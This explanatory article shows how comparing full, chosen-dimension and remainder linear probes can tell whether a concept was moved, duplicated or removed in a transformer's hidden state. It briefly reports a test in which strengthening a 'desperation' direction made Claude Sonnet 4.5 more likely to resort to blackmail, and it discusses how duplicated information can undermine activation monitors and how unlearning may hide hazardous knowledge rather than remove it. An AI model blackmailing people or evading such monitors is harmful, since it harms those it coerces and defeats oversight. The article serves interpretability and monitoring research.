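# Linear probes as a test of whether information was moved or duplicated across a model's hidden dimensions

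## What does it mean for a model's information to be moved or duplicated?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those lists, without changing the network, to find out which properties of the input the numbers predict. Most probing work tests whether a property is present at all. When a training method or an edit has put a concept into a few chosen numbers, probes can also help show whether the concept was moved, so that the other numbers no longer carry it, or duplicated, so that they still do.

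A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn colour sums such as "red + blue = purple". At each word, it computes a list of numbers, say 64 of them. Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, has trained a model like this so that "red" goes to the first of the 64, and posts progress notes on a Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*. Someone who wants the model to lose red could set the first number to zero everywhere. This works if red was nowhere else, but if the other 63 numbers also carry it, later layers may carry on much as before, and the deletion has mostly just hidden red from anyone who inspects the first number.

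z0u, in *SCA2*, the code repository for the same project, describes this danger for people who search a finished model for a concept: they can miss some of the redundant places where it sits, and suppressing the ones they found may leave the rest intact. The project's remedy is to fix the place during training. That seems a sensible idea, but deciding where red goes doesn't settle whether red is also somewhere else.

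The *hidden state* is the list of numbers h = (h₁, …, h₆₄) that the network computes for an input at a given layer and, in a language model, at a given token (a word or piece of a word). A *dimension* is one coordinate of the hidden state, such as h₁. A *direction* is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, and need not match a single dimension. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Later layers read that sum through linear maps, so they can use a direction as easily as a dimension.

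### Reading a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe for red has one weight per dimension, w = (w₁, …, w₆₄), and a constant b. It predicts "red" if

$$w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{64}h_{64} + b > 0$$

and "not red" otherwise. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a version for many classes at once, with a row of weights for each class, and compared their probes to thermometers: instruments that take a reading at many places without affecting what they measure.

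Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the procedure in four steps: running the network on labelled examples and saving the hidden states; freezing the network so that its own weights no longer change; adjusting w and b until the probe predicts the labels as well as it can; and scoring the probe on examples it did not train on. Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so the third step can't get stuck in a second-best solution. A poor score is therefore due mostly to the hidden states or a shortage of examples, rather than to bad luck in training.

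The fourth step matters because a probe can fit its training examples even when the hidden states carry no information about the labels. With 64 weights and a constant, it can fit *any* assignment of labels to 65 hidden states, including random labels, unless the states are affinely dependent. Accuracy on held-out examples doesn't have this problem, so it is the figure people should quote.

Even then, a probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The minimum comparison is with *chance accuracy*, the accuracy of a probe that ignores the hidden state and always gives the most common answer. Chance accuracy is 50% if half the examples are red, but close to 100% if red is rare. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski,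 2025), which introduced the method behind the colour transformer, labelled about 83 of 96,064 training samples as red. On data with that mix, a probe that always answers "not red" is right 99.9% of the time. This is one reason Bau Lab advises balancing the classes first.

### Four outcomes

We divide the 64 dimensions into the chosen ones (here only dimension 1) and the remaining 63. We call red *readable* from a set of dimensions if a linear probe trained on those dimensions alone clearly beats chance accuracy on held-out examples. Suppose red was readable from the other 63 dimensions before anyone modified the model.

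Red has *moved* if a linear probe can now read it from dimension 1 but no longer from the other 63. It has been *duplicated* if a probe can now read it from dimension 1 and still from the other 63, and *removed* if no linear probe can read it from all 64 together. Each test needs a new probe trained on the modified model's hidden states, since an old probe can fail just because the network now represents red differently.

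A concept is *spread* across a set of dimensions when a probe can read it well from many of them together but only poorly from any one. Suppose that half the tokens are red, that each of the 63 remaining dimensions is on average 0.5 higher for red tokens, and that each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe on a single dimension is then right about 60% of the time, while a probe on all 63 is right about 98% of the time, because the small differences add up faster than the noise does. Checking the remaining dimensions one by one would therefore wrongly suggest that they hold almost no information about red.

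Something like this seems to be common in real language models, at least for facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. (Their neurons are units inside a layer, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they are not the same thing as dimensions of the hidden state.)

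Whether information counts as removed depends on what a probe can read, not on what the model does. A model that stops giving the right answers can still contain the information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

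Information can also be present without being readable. Alain and Bengio trained probes after each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what a photograph showed, using the average value of each channel as the probe's input. The probes were wrong 94% of the time after the first block and 31% after the last. The later blocks put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use, but they couldn't add information about the photograph, because everything they received came from the earlier blocks.

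The colour transformer is a neater example because it scales each hidden state to length 1, which means the squares of its 64 numbers sum to 1. If h₁ is 0.9 for a red token, the other 63 numbers have a combined length of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. That is large enough for a probe to detect red, since its weights can magnify small differences, so a high value in dimension 1 is no evidence that information about red has left the other dimensions. If h₁ is 1 for red, the other 63 numbers are all zero, while for a colour with nothing in dimension 1 they have length 1. Anything that measures their length can therefore pick out red, but a linear probe may well fail to, because a weighted sum can't measure length.

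### Why one measurement is not enough

"Moved" and "duplicated" describe a change, so either claim requires a measurement from before the modification, or from an otherwise identical model that was never modified. Measurements of the modified model alone can only show where information is now. If red is readable from dimension 1 and also from the other 63 dimensions, it is *redundant*, and if it is readable from dimension 1 alone, it is *concentrated*. Either could have been true without the modification.

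Probes also find information that training did not put there. Alain and Bengio probed a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A good probe score in a modified model may thus reflect little more than information carried through from the input.

If a method edits a finished network, researchers can probe the same network before and after the edit. If a method acts from the first step of training, there is no earlier state in which the concept had a place, so they have to compare the network with another trained in the same way but without the method. In that case, "left its old place" means "is absent from where it would otherwise have been". This is a weaker claim, because two networks trained separately need not store the same information in corresponding dimensions.

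In a transformer, duplication is arguably the default. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw only hints of components that do this, by writing the negative of what is already there. An edit that makes a layer write red into dimension 1 doesn't remove red from where it was stored before, unless someone builds that in or training happens to produce it.

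### Both words depend on how one divides the dimensions

Suppose that for every token h₁ = h₂ = r, where r is how red the colour is, and that the other 62 dimensions carry nothing about red. With dimension 1 as the chosen one, red is readable there and readable again from the remainder, thanks to dimension 2. That looks like a textbook duplicate. But plot h₁ against h₂ and all the tokens lie on one line through the origin, in the direction (1, 1). Turn the axes by 45 degrees and the new coordinates are

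$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,r, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = 0$$

All of the red is now in u, and v has none. Two copies have become one direction, and nobody has touched the network.

A transformer's design does not favour one set of axes either. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, however, the original axes are somewhat special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. Anchoring red to dimension 1 deliberately makes that axis special.

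How we divide the hidden state depends on what we plan to do to it, so the verdict isn't arbitrary. If we set h₁ to zero, h₂ = r remains, so red was duplicated for that purpose. If we instead subtract from each hidden state its component along (1, 1), (r, r) becomes (0, 0), so for that purpose there was only one copy. A claim that red has moved should always include the dimensions or directions it refers to.

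Some redundancy remains however the axes are rotated. Suppose that a model represents red as (1, 0) in some contexts and as (0, 1) in others, with every other colour at (0, 0). Subtracting the component along (1, 1) leaves the red tokens at (½, −½) and (−½, ½), still clearly separate from the other colours. Removing red requires deleting both dimensions. Fraser found something similar in an experiment without anchoring, described on Manifund. A model trained on colours both by name and by numeric code, but never with the two in one equation, used different internal representations for them.

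The division also covers only one hidden state, at one layer and one token. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which read from the residual stream at one token and write to it at another. So red can be confined to dimension 1 at the word "red" and still be readable from many dimensions three words later.

### Who needs the answer

People who want to steer a model by changing one number need to know whether later layers could be getting the concept from somewhere else. If a second copy stays unchanged, turning down h₁ may have little or no effect. A probe can't show whether the model uses a given copy at all. Even a concept that has moved without leaving a copy behind may not give them a simple dial. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on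 how strongly it is applied.

Duplication is less of a problem for monitoring. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes directions that Anthropic's researchers found in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one for desperation. Strengthening it made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, and Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in such directions as an early warning. A second copy of the information doesn't harm this kind of monitor while the two copies agree. It becomes a problem if they diverge, for instance because further training changes the copy that drives behaviour but not the one being monitored.

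Deletion is the demanding case because one surviving copy can be enough to make it fail. Fraser and Wielopolski had some success with it in a much smaller network, an autoencoder that compresses a colour into five numbers and then reconstructs it. They kept red in the first number, pushed other colours out of it during training, and then zeroed the weights leading into and out of it. The mean squared error on pure red, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1, rose from 0.00 to 0.34. Answering with a random colour would give an expected error of ⅓, so the decoder seems to have had almost no information left about red. When they had not pushed other colours out, the same operation damaged cyan as badly as red. This is the opposite problem from a surviving copy, because the chosen dimension contains something besides red. Probing the remaining dimensions for red would not reveal it.

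Everything in that autoencoder has to pass through the five numbers, so there are few other places where a second copy could be stored. A transformer has many more routes from input to output. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether a transformer could bypass the anchored dimension through its residual connections. As of the latest update on Manifund, Fraser had not yet tried to intervene on red in the colour transformer.

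## How does comparing full and reduced probes tell the two apart?

Testing whether information about red left the other 63 dimensions of the colour transformer takes three probe scores from the anchored model and three from an otherwise identical unanchored model. These scores are easy to get, but several natural ways of interpreting them give the wrong answer.

### Collecting the six scores

1. Decide which dimensions are the chosen ones before looking at any score. If the modification targets a direction rather than a dimension, rotate the axes first so that the direction becomes a coordinate.
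2. Run both models on the same labelled inputs and save the hidden states at the same layer and token. Keep some of the inputs back for scoring.
3. For each model, train three new linear probes for the concept: a full probe on all 64 dimensions, a chosen-dimension probe on dimension 1 alone, and a remainder probe on the other 63.
4. Score all six probes on the inputs kept back, and work out chance accuracy on those inputs.
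5. Compare the six scores with each other and with chance.

Finding out what can be read without dimension 1 requires training a probe without it, because the full probe's weights don't show which dimensions contain the information. If dimensions 1 and 2 are exact copies of each other, a full probe does equally well with all of its weight on dimension 1, all of it on dimension 2, or any split, so a weight of zero on dimension 2 doesn't mean there is nothing to read there. A large weight doesn't show that a dimension contains the information, either. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity to predict and d is a disturbance. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, although x₂ contains no trace of s.

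The three scores for one model are also a check on how well the probes were trained. A full probe can put zero weight on some dimensions, so the best full probe is at least as good as the best probe on any part. If the measured full score is clearly lower than one of the others, the most likely cause is too few training examples for 64 weights.

Using the same inputs for both models matters because a probe's score can fall when only the data have changed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then probed them for the studies' total precision, which depends partly on a hidden quantity that the models have to infer. On data that revealed less about this quantity, the largest model's R² (the share of the variance that a probe predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best R² achievable from the whole input also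 fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. On a scale from the R² achievable with a simple part of the input (0%) to the best achievable with the whole input (100%), the model's score rose from 78% to 82%. If the old data had gone through an unmodified model and the new data through a modified one, the drop in R² would have been wrongly attributed to the modification.

### Sufficient and exclusive dimensions

We call the chosen dimensions *sufficient* if the chosen-dimension probe does as well as the full probe, and *exclusive* if the remainder probe does no better than chance. Dimensions can be sufficient without being exclusive, though the two properties are easy to confuse. If dimension 1 predicts red as well as the whole hidden state does, it would still do so if dimension 2 held a perfect copy of red, so only the remainder probe can rule out such a copy.

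We can claim that red has moved to dimension 1 only if that dimension is both sufficient and exclusive in the modified model, and two further conditions hold. First, the chosen-dimension probe must beat chance in the modified model. If the modification destroyed red altogether, all three probes score at chance, and dimension 1 is trivially sufficient and exclusive. Second, the remainder probe must beat chance in the *unmodified* model, because otherwise the remaining dimensions had no information about red to lose.

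The unmodified model's chosen-dimension score is probably the least important of the six, but it helps avoid mistaking a deletion for a move. If red was already readable from dimension 1 and also from the other dimensions, a modification that removes it from the others has only deleted a copy.

### A concept with known signal and noise

Let y be +1 for red and −1 for not red, equally often, and let each dimension be

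$$h_i = s_i\,y + n_i$$

where sᵢ is the strength of the signal in dimension i and the nᵢ are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe with weights w computes

$$w \cdot h = y\,(w \cdot s) + w \cdot n$$

and answers "red" if this is positive. The noise term has a standard deviation of |w|, the length of w, so the probe is right with probability Φ(w·s / |w|), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The ratio is largest when w points in the same direction as s, and then

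$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(|s|), \qquad |s| = \sqrt{s_1^2 + \dots + s_{64}^2}$$

Accuracy depends only on the length of the signal vector. A signal of length 2 gives an accuracy of 97.7%, whether it lies entirely in one dimension or is spread over 63.

Suppose the unmodified model has no signal in dimension 1 and a signal of length 2 in the remaining dimensions. The full and remainder probes then score 97.7%, and the chosen-dimension probe scores 50%. If a modification moves the whole signal into dimension 1, the full probe still scores 97.7%, but the chosen-dimension probe rises to 97.7% and the remainder probe falls to 50%.

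If the modification instead gives dimension 1 a signal of 2 with noise of its own, and the remainder keeps what it had, the full signal has length √(4 + 4), or about 2.83. The full probe then scores 99.8%, and each of the other two scores 97.7%. The full score goes up because combining two readings of the same information, each with its own noise, reduces the effect of the noise.

Whether duplication raises the full score depends on the noise in the two copies. Suppose that a layer copies a dimension's value exactly, so that h₁ = h₂ = 2y + n with the same n in both. Combining the two is then no better than using one, and all three probes score 97.7%. The full score is the same as before the modification, as it is after a move, so an unchanged full score doesn't rule out duplication. If the noise in the two copies has a correlation of ρ, the squared length of the signal is in effect 8/(1 +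 ρ), which gives a full score of 99.0% when ρ is one half. Neuroscientists have the same problem with groups of neurons. According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, correlations between neurons can increase, decrease or leave unchanged the information that a population carries.

Shared noise is probably the more realistic case for a transformer, since a layer that copies red from one dimension to another presumably copies the noise too. So we should expect the full score to be of little use for detecting duplication in practice. The remainder score does separate the two cases, since it is 50% after a move and 97.7% after a duplication, whether or not the copies share noise.

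Partial moves are harder to classify. Suppose dimension 1 ends up with a signal of 1.9 and the remainder keeps 0.6. The full probe scores 97.7%, the chosen-dimension probe 97.1%, and the remainder probe 72.6%. Many people would accept the 0.6-point gap between the first two as sufficiency, but the third score shows that zeroing dimension 1 would still leave some information about red. Most of the signal has moved, and the best way to report this is to give all three scores.

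Accuracy is also a poor measure of *how much* has moved, because it flattens out near 100%. If the remainder's signal falls from 4 to 2, it loses three quarters of its squared length, but the remainder probe's accuracy falls only from 99.997% to 97.7%.

### A remainder at chance can still matter

Exclusivity has a weakness of its own. Suppose that dimension 1 and one of the remaining dimensions are

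$$h_1 = y + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

where n is normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, and that the other 62 carry nothing relevant. A probe on dimension 1 alone is right Φ(1/5) of the time, or 57.9%. A probe on the remainder is right 50% of the time, because n has nothing to do with y. But h₁ − h₂ = y, so a full probe with the weights (1, −1) is right every time.

Statisticians call a variable like h₂ a *suppressor*, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites work on them from as early as 1941. Suppressors can arise in ordinary data. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may predict the disease better if it corrects blood pressure for age, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease. The colour transformer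 would have a suppressor if dimension 1 rose with both redness and brightness and another dimension tracked only brightness.

Even an imperfect correction can make a large difference. If h₂ also has noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 1, the best full probe still gets 84.6%.

Dimension 1 is exclusive here but a long way from sufficient, and whether that is a problem depends on what someone wants to do with it:

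- Deletion works. Setting h₁ to zero leaves only n, from which nobody can recover red.
- Monitoring fails, since dimension 1 on its own is barely better than a coin toss.
- Steering works only in one form. If later layers use h₁ − h₂, adding 2 to h₁ turns "not red" into "red". Setting h₁ to a fixed value of 1 gives 1 − n, which is mostly noise.

The main reason to train a full probe is to detect that dimension 1 depends on other dimensions, which the other scores can't show. The full probe adds little to the choice between moved and duplicated. This dependence is also why "clearly better than chance" is too low a bar for the chosen dimensions. With enough examples, 57.9% is clearly better than chance, and someone with only the chosen-dimension and remainder scores might well report that red had moved.

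The following table lists the scores for all these cases. The first row is the unmodified model in every case except the last two. Those two can have any unmodified model with an informative remainder.

| Case | Full | Chosen | Remainder | Sufficient? | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% | no | no |
| Moved | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | yes | yes |
| Duplicated, separate noise | 99.8% | 97.7% | 97.7% | nearly | no |
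| Duplicated, shared noise | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | yes | no |
| Mostly moved | 97.7% | 97.1% | 72.6% | nearly | no |
| Removed | 50% | 50% | 50% | trivially | trivially |
| Noise-cancelling | 100% | 57.9% | 50% | no | yes |

### Usable information

Accuracy only counts right answers, so it can't distinguish a probe that is certain on half of the examples and at chance on the rest from one that is moderately confident on all of them. Bits are a finer unit, but Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the wrong quantity for probing.

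*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted, encrypted messages to show how mutual information differs from usable information. The messages have high mutual information, in Shannon's sense, with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but nobody without that power can use the information. Mutual information also can't increase through computation, so it wouldn't reflect the improvement that Alain and Bengio found with probes across the blocks of ResNet-50.

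Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the predictor. They fix a family V of functions that the predictor may use, here the linear probes that output a probability for each answer. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the average surprise of the best probe in the family:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

where f[x](y) is the probability that probe f assigns to the correct answer y after receiving x. *Usable information*, which they call V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with the best constant prediction:

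$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If half of the examples are red, usable information ranges from 0 bits for a useless set of dimensions to 1 bit for a perfect one. It is never negative because Xu and colleagues require the family of probes to include some that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. For linear regression with fixed normal noise, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target, up to a choice of units, so the measure also applies to continuous concepts such as *how* red a colour is.

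A linear classifier trained in the usual way already minimizes the average surprise on its training examples, so its average surprise on held-out examples estimates H_V(Y | X). The same six probes therefore give six amounts of usable information without new experiments. In the example above, a signal of length 2 gives 0.91 bits and a signal of length 2.83 gives 0.99 bits.

Bits and accuracy usually rank dimensions in the same order, but not always. If a dimension reveals y perfectly for half of the tokens and is zero for the other half, a probe on it is right 75% of the time and the dimension holds 0.5 bits. A dimension that equals y for three quarters of the tokens and −y for the rest also gives 75% accuracy, but holds only 0.19 bits. Reporting accuracy alone hides this difference.

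### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to measure what a hidden state adds to something already known, such as which word it belongs to. The usual approach had been to probe the hidden state and the word separately, then subtract the word's score from the hidden state's. They point out that the result can be negative even when the hidden state adds information. For example, a hidden state that held only the part-of-speech information missing from the word itself would score lower than the word.

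Their alternative is to train one probe on the baseline B together with the hidden state φ(X), train another on the baseline with a row of zeros in place of the hidden state, and take the difference:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\, \varphi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

The zeros are a placeholder, and training on B alone works just as well. If performance is measured by surprise, the difference between the two probes estimates the usable information that φ(X) adds once B is known. In ELMo, an early language model, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information already available from the word.

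Conditional probing can be applied to a divided hidden state by treating the chosen dimensions as the baseline and the remaining dimensions as the addition. The conditional usable information of the remainder is then the full probe's bits minus the chosen-dimension probe's bits, which is the gap that sufficiency requires to be zero. The six-score procedure therefore already includes conditional probing.

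Conditional probing can't detect a duplicate on its own, because a good copy adds almost no information beyond what dimension 1 already contains. The remainder adds 0 bits to dimension 1 both after a move and after a duplication with shared noise. After a duplication with separate noise, it adds only 0.08 bits, although a probe of the remainder by itself would find 0.91. In the noise-cancelling case, the remainder has 0 bits by itself but adds about 0.97 to dimension 1.

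The opposite subtraction, the full probe's bits minus the remainder probe's, is more useful for deletion because it gives the amount of linearly readable information that deleting dimension 1 would destroy. That amount is 0.91 bits if red has moved and zero if a copy with the same noise survives elsewhere.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

These cases fit a scheme from *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), which splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from either source, each source may have *unique* information that the other lacks, and *synergistic* information is available only from the two together. In the paper's examples, all the information is redundant if both sources are copies of the target, and all of it is unique to one source if that source is a copy and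 the other never varies. In a third example, the target is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1 (the "exclusive or"). All the information is then synergistic, because neither bit alone reveals anything about the target, but the pair determines it.

Let C be the chosen dimensions and R the remainder, and write U for a unique part. Then

$$I(C) = U_C + \text{Red}$$
$$I(R) = U_R + \text{Red}$$
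$$I(C, R) = U_C + U_R + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

The chosen-dimension, remainder and full probes measure the left-hand sides. Before the modification, all the information about red is unique to the remainder. A move makes it unique to dimension 1, a perfect copy makes it redundant, and in the noise-cancelling case nearly all of it is synergistic.

The equations also show why a claim that red has moved requires both properties. If the remainder is at chance, then I(R) = 0, so U_R and Red must both be zero as long as no part is negative. If the chosen dimensions are sufficient, then I(C, R) = I(C), so U_R and Syn must both be zero. Together the two conditions leave only U_C. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact definition of redundancy, which is widely disputed.

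There are four unknown parts but only three measurements. Subtracting doesn't get around this:

$$I(C) + I(R) - I(C, R) = \text{Red} - \text{Syn}$$

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) used the left-hand side to measure redundancy between two halves of an agent's hidden state, and found 0.6 nats (about 0.87 bits) of shared information about nearby obstacles. If the three underlying estimates are right, the redundancy was at least that large, since any synergy would have lowered the result. A result of zero would have been harder to interpret, because redundancy and synergy can cancel. Williams and Beer describe a case with half a bit of each.

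Getting separate numbers requires an added definition of one of the parts, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains. A simple and popular choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(C) and I(R). *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) notes that this rule depends only on the amounts of information and ignores what happens on individual examples.

That can matter for a model like Fraser's, which represented colour names and numeric codes differently. Suppose half of the tokens are names and half are codes. Suppose also that dimension 1 equals y for names and 0 for codes, and dimension 2 equals 0 for names and y for codes. Each dimension holds half a bit, and the two together hold one bit. The smaller-of-two rule gives half a bit of redundancy, and so does Williams and Beer's own measure, even though no token has the concept in both dimensions.

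*Redundant Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2021) uses a method closer to probing. It trains one probe on each source, requires the two to make the same prediction on every example, and counts as redundant whatever they can still predict. This gives zero for the names and codes, which seems right, but it gives a strange answer for a duplicate with separate noise. Any reading of dimension 1 can then occur with any reading of the copy, so the two probes can *always* agree only by making a constant prediction. Applied strictly, the rule gives zero redundancy, and the equations then force the synergy to be −0.84 bits. The smaller-of-two rule gives 0.91 bits of redundancy for the same case. According to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), there are at least 19 approaches and no consensus on the best one. The remainder probe's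 score seems safer to report than any of them.

Linear probes cannot always use the Shannon information that Williams and Beer decompose. In the exclusive-or example, the linear probe with the lowest average surprise has all its weights at zero, so the full probe would find 0 bits where Shannon's measure gives 1. A linear probe can detect the form of synergy in which noise cancels, because subtraction is a weighted sum, but it may miss other forms.

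Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) nevertheless used the decomposition in practice in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They compared language models before and after *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget certain texts. Their two sources were the original and modified models' hidden states for the same text, rather than two parts of one hidden state. The concept was whether the text belonged to the set to be forgotten. They trained a logistic probe on each source and penalized disagreement between the probes instead of strictly requiring agreement.

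In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the texts, left 0.41 bits shared between the original and unlearned versions. RMU, which targets the hidden states, left 0.08 bits. A model retrained from scratch without the texts shared 0.002 bits with the original.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of bits. Under the equations, the shared part and the part unique to the original model should add up to everything the original's hidden state reveals. That total should be the same for every method, since the original model is the same, but Goel and colleagues' figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU.

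## How widely is a concept spread before anyone modifies the model?

Fraser wants red in one dimension out of 64. That would be unusual if unmodified models spread red across many dimensions, as most networks that researchers have examined seem to do with concepts. Researchers can discard most of the dimensions and still read many concepts from the rest. So we should expect a remainder probe to score well on nearly any unmodified model.

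### Throwing away most of the dimensions

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues made an early measurement in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). For each of two language models, BERT and XLNet, they joined the hidden states from all 13 layers into one list of 9,984 numbers per word. They grouped dimensions whose values rose and fell together over about 44,000 words of text, kept one dimension from each group at random, and trained new classifiers on the dimensions they kept. They could discard 85% of the dimensions in BERT and 92% in XLNet without losing average accuracy on their language tasks.

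A better interpretation of these figures is that 1,500 dimensions were enough, and that it didn't matter much which 1,500. They don't show that 85% of BERT's dimensions were copies, because at the threshold used, groups could merge when the absolute correlations between their members averaged only about 0.3.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked the dimensions for each task and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy. For parts of speech, BERT needed 290 dimensions. To judge whether two questions mean the same thing, it needed only 10, which may be partly because they had first trained it further on that task. They count all the other dimensions as "redundant or irrelevant", but a remainder probe can read a concept only from the redundant ones.

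In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the dimensions in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. In a ResNet-50, where that layer has 2,048 dimensions, a random 20% came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at telling ten kinds of object apart. Different random subsets of the same size gave similar results. If nearly any fifth is enough, we could divide the layer into five separate fifths and read the concept from each, so the dimensions left out of any one subset can't be irrelevant.

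Redundancy depends on the task and on the width of the layer. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, Nanda and colleagues needed 10% of the dimensions for the ten kinds of object, 50% for a hundred kinds, and 80% for 102 kinds of flower. When they retrained the network with only 8 dimensions in that layer, they needed over 90% of them. A five-number autoencoder like Fraser and Wielopolski's should therefore have much less natural redundancy than a wide transformer, so success on the autoencoder is weak evidence of success on the transformer.

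Training a model to concentrate information in a layer's first dimensions didn't remove the redundancy. Nanda and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained so that the first 8 dimensions would work on their own, as would the first 16, the first 32 and so on. Random subsets of dimensions from the whole layer still did well. They conjecture that redundancy arises naturally in wide layers.

A probe on a small random subset of dimensions can score well even if no dimension duplicates another. In the signal-and-noise model, each dimension has its own independent noise. If the dimensions are equally informative, the signal in a random fraction f of them is √f times as long as the full signal. For example, if the full signal has a length of 4, the signal in a fifth of the dimensions has a length of about 1.79. A probe on all the dimensions then scores 99.997%, and a probe on a fifth of them scores 96.3%.

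### Concepts that share neurons

Networks also spread concepts because they have more concepts than dimensions. In *superposition*, a network gives many concepts their own directions in a smaller number of dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This works well if only a few of the concepts are present at once, although they still interfere with each other somewhat. As a result, single units respond to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma language model that responds to chemical, biological and software-related text. Brains may do something similar. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Because of superposition, a modification that should move red has to move it out of dimensions that also carry other concepts.

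In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how few neurons a probe needs to detect a property of text. They trained *sparse probes*, linear probes that use at most k neurons, for over 100 properties in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These neurons are inside a layer, as in Shone and Dunlap's work, and are not dimensions of the hidden state.

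The researchers found that the phrase "social security" activated three neurons in one layer. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they checked. French text, in contrast, seemed to have its own neurons. Setting one of these to zero in the smallest model raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French by 8% on average, while zeroing one French neuron in the largest model raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model may well have had other neurons with the same function, but a small effect from one deletion doesn't prove this.

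A probe may need several neurons because the concept is a union of narrower ones, rather than because it is in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" does badly with one neuron and well with several.

They also warn that sparse probes can miss redundant neurons, because the smallest sufficient set leaves out second copies. They suggest pruning repeatedly to list them all. Like the chosen-dimension probe, the smallest workable k shows how few neurons suffice, but not how many encode the concept.

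More recent work is divided on how widely concepts are spread. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes a shift away from individual neurons towards directions and curved surfaces in the whole hidden state. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states into more interpretable parts. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

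This doesn't really conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many neurons, although it seems to. A hundred neurons is a tiny share of a language model, but far too many for someone who wants to turn a concept off by changing one number. The relevant information may also exist outside the set of neurons that can control a behaviour.

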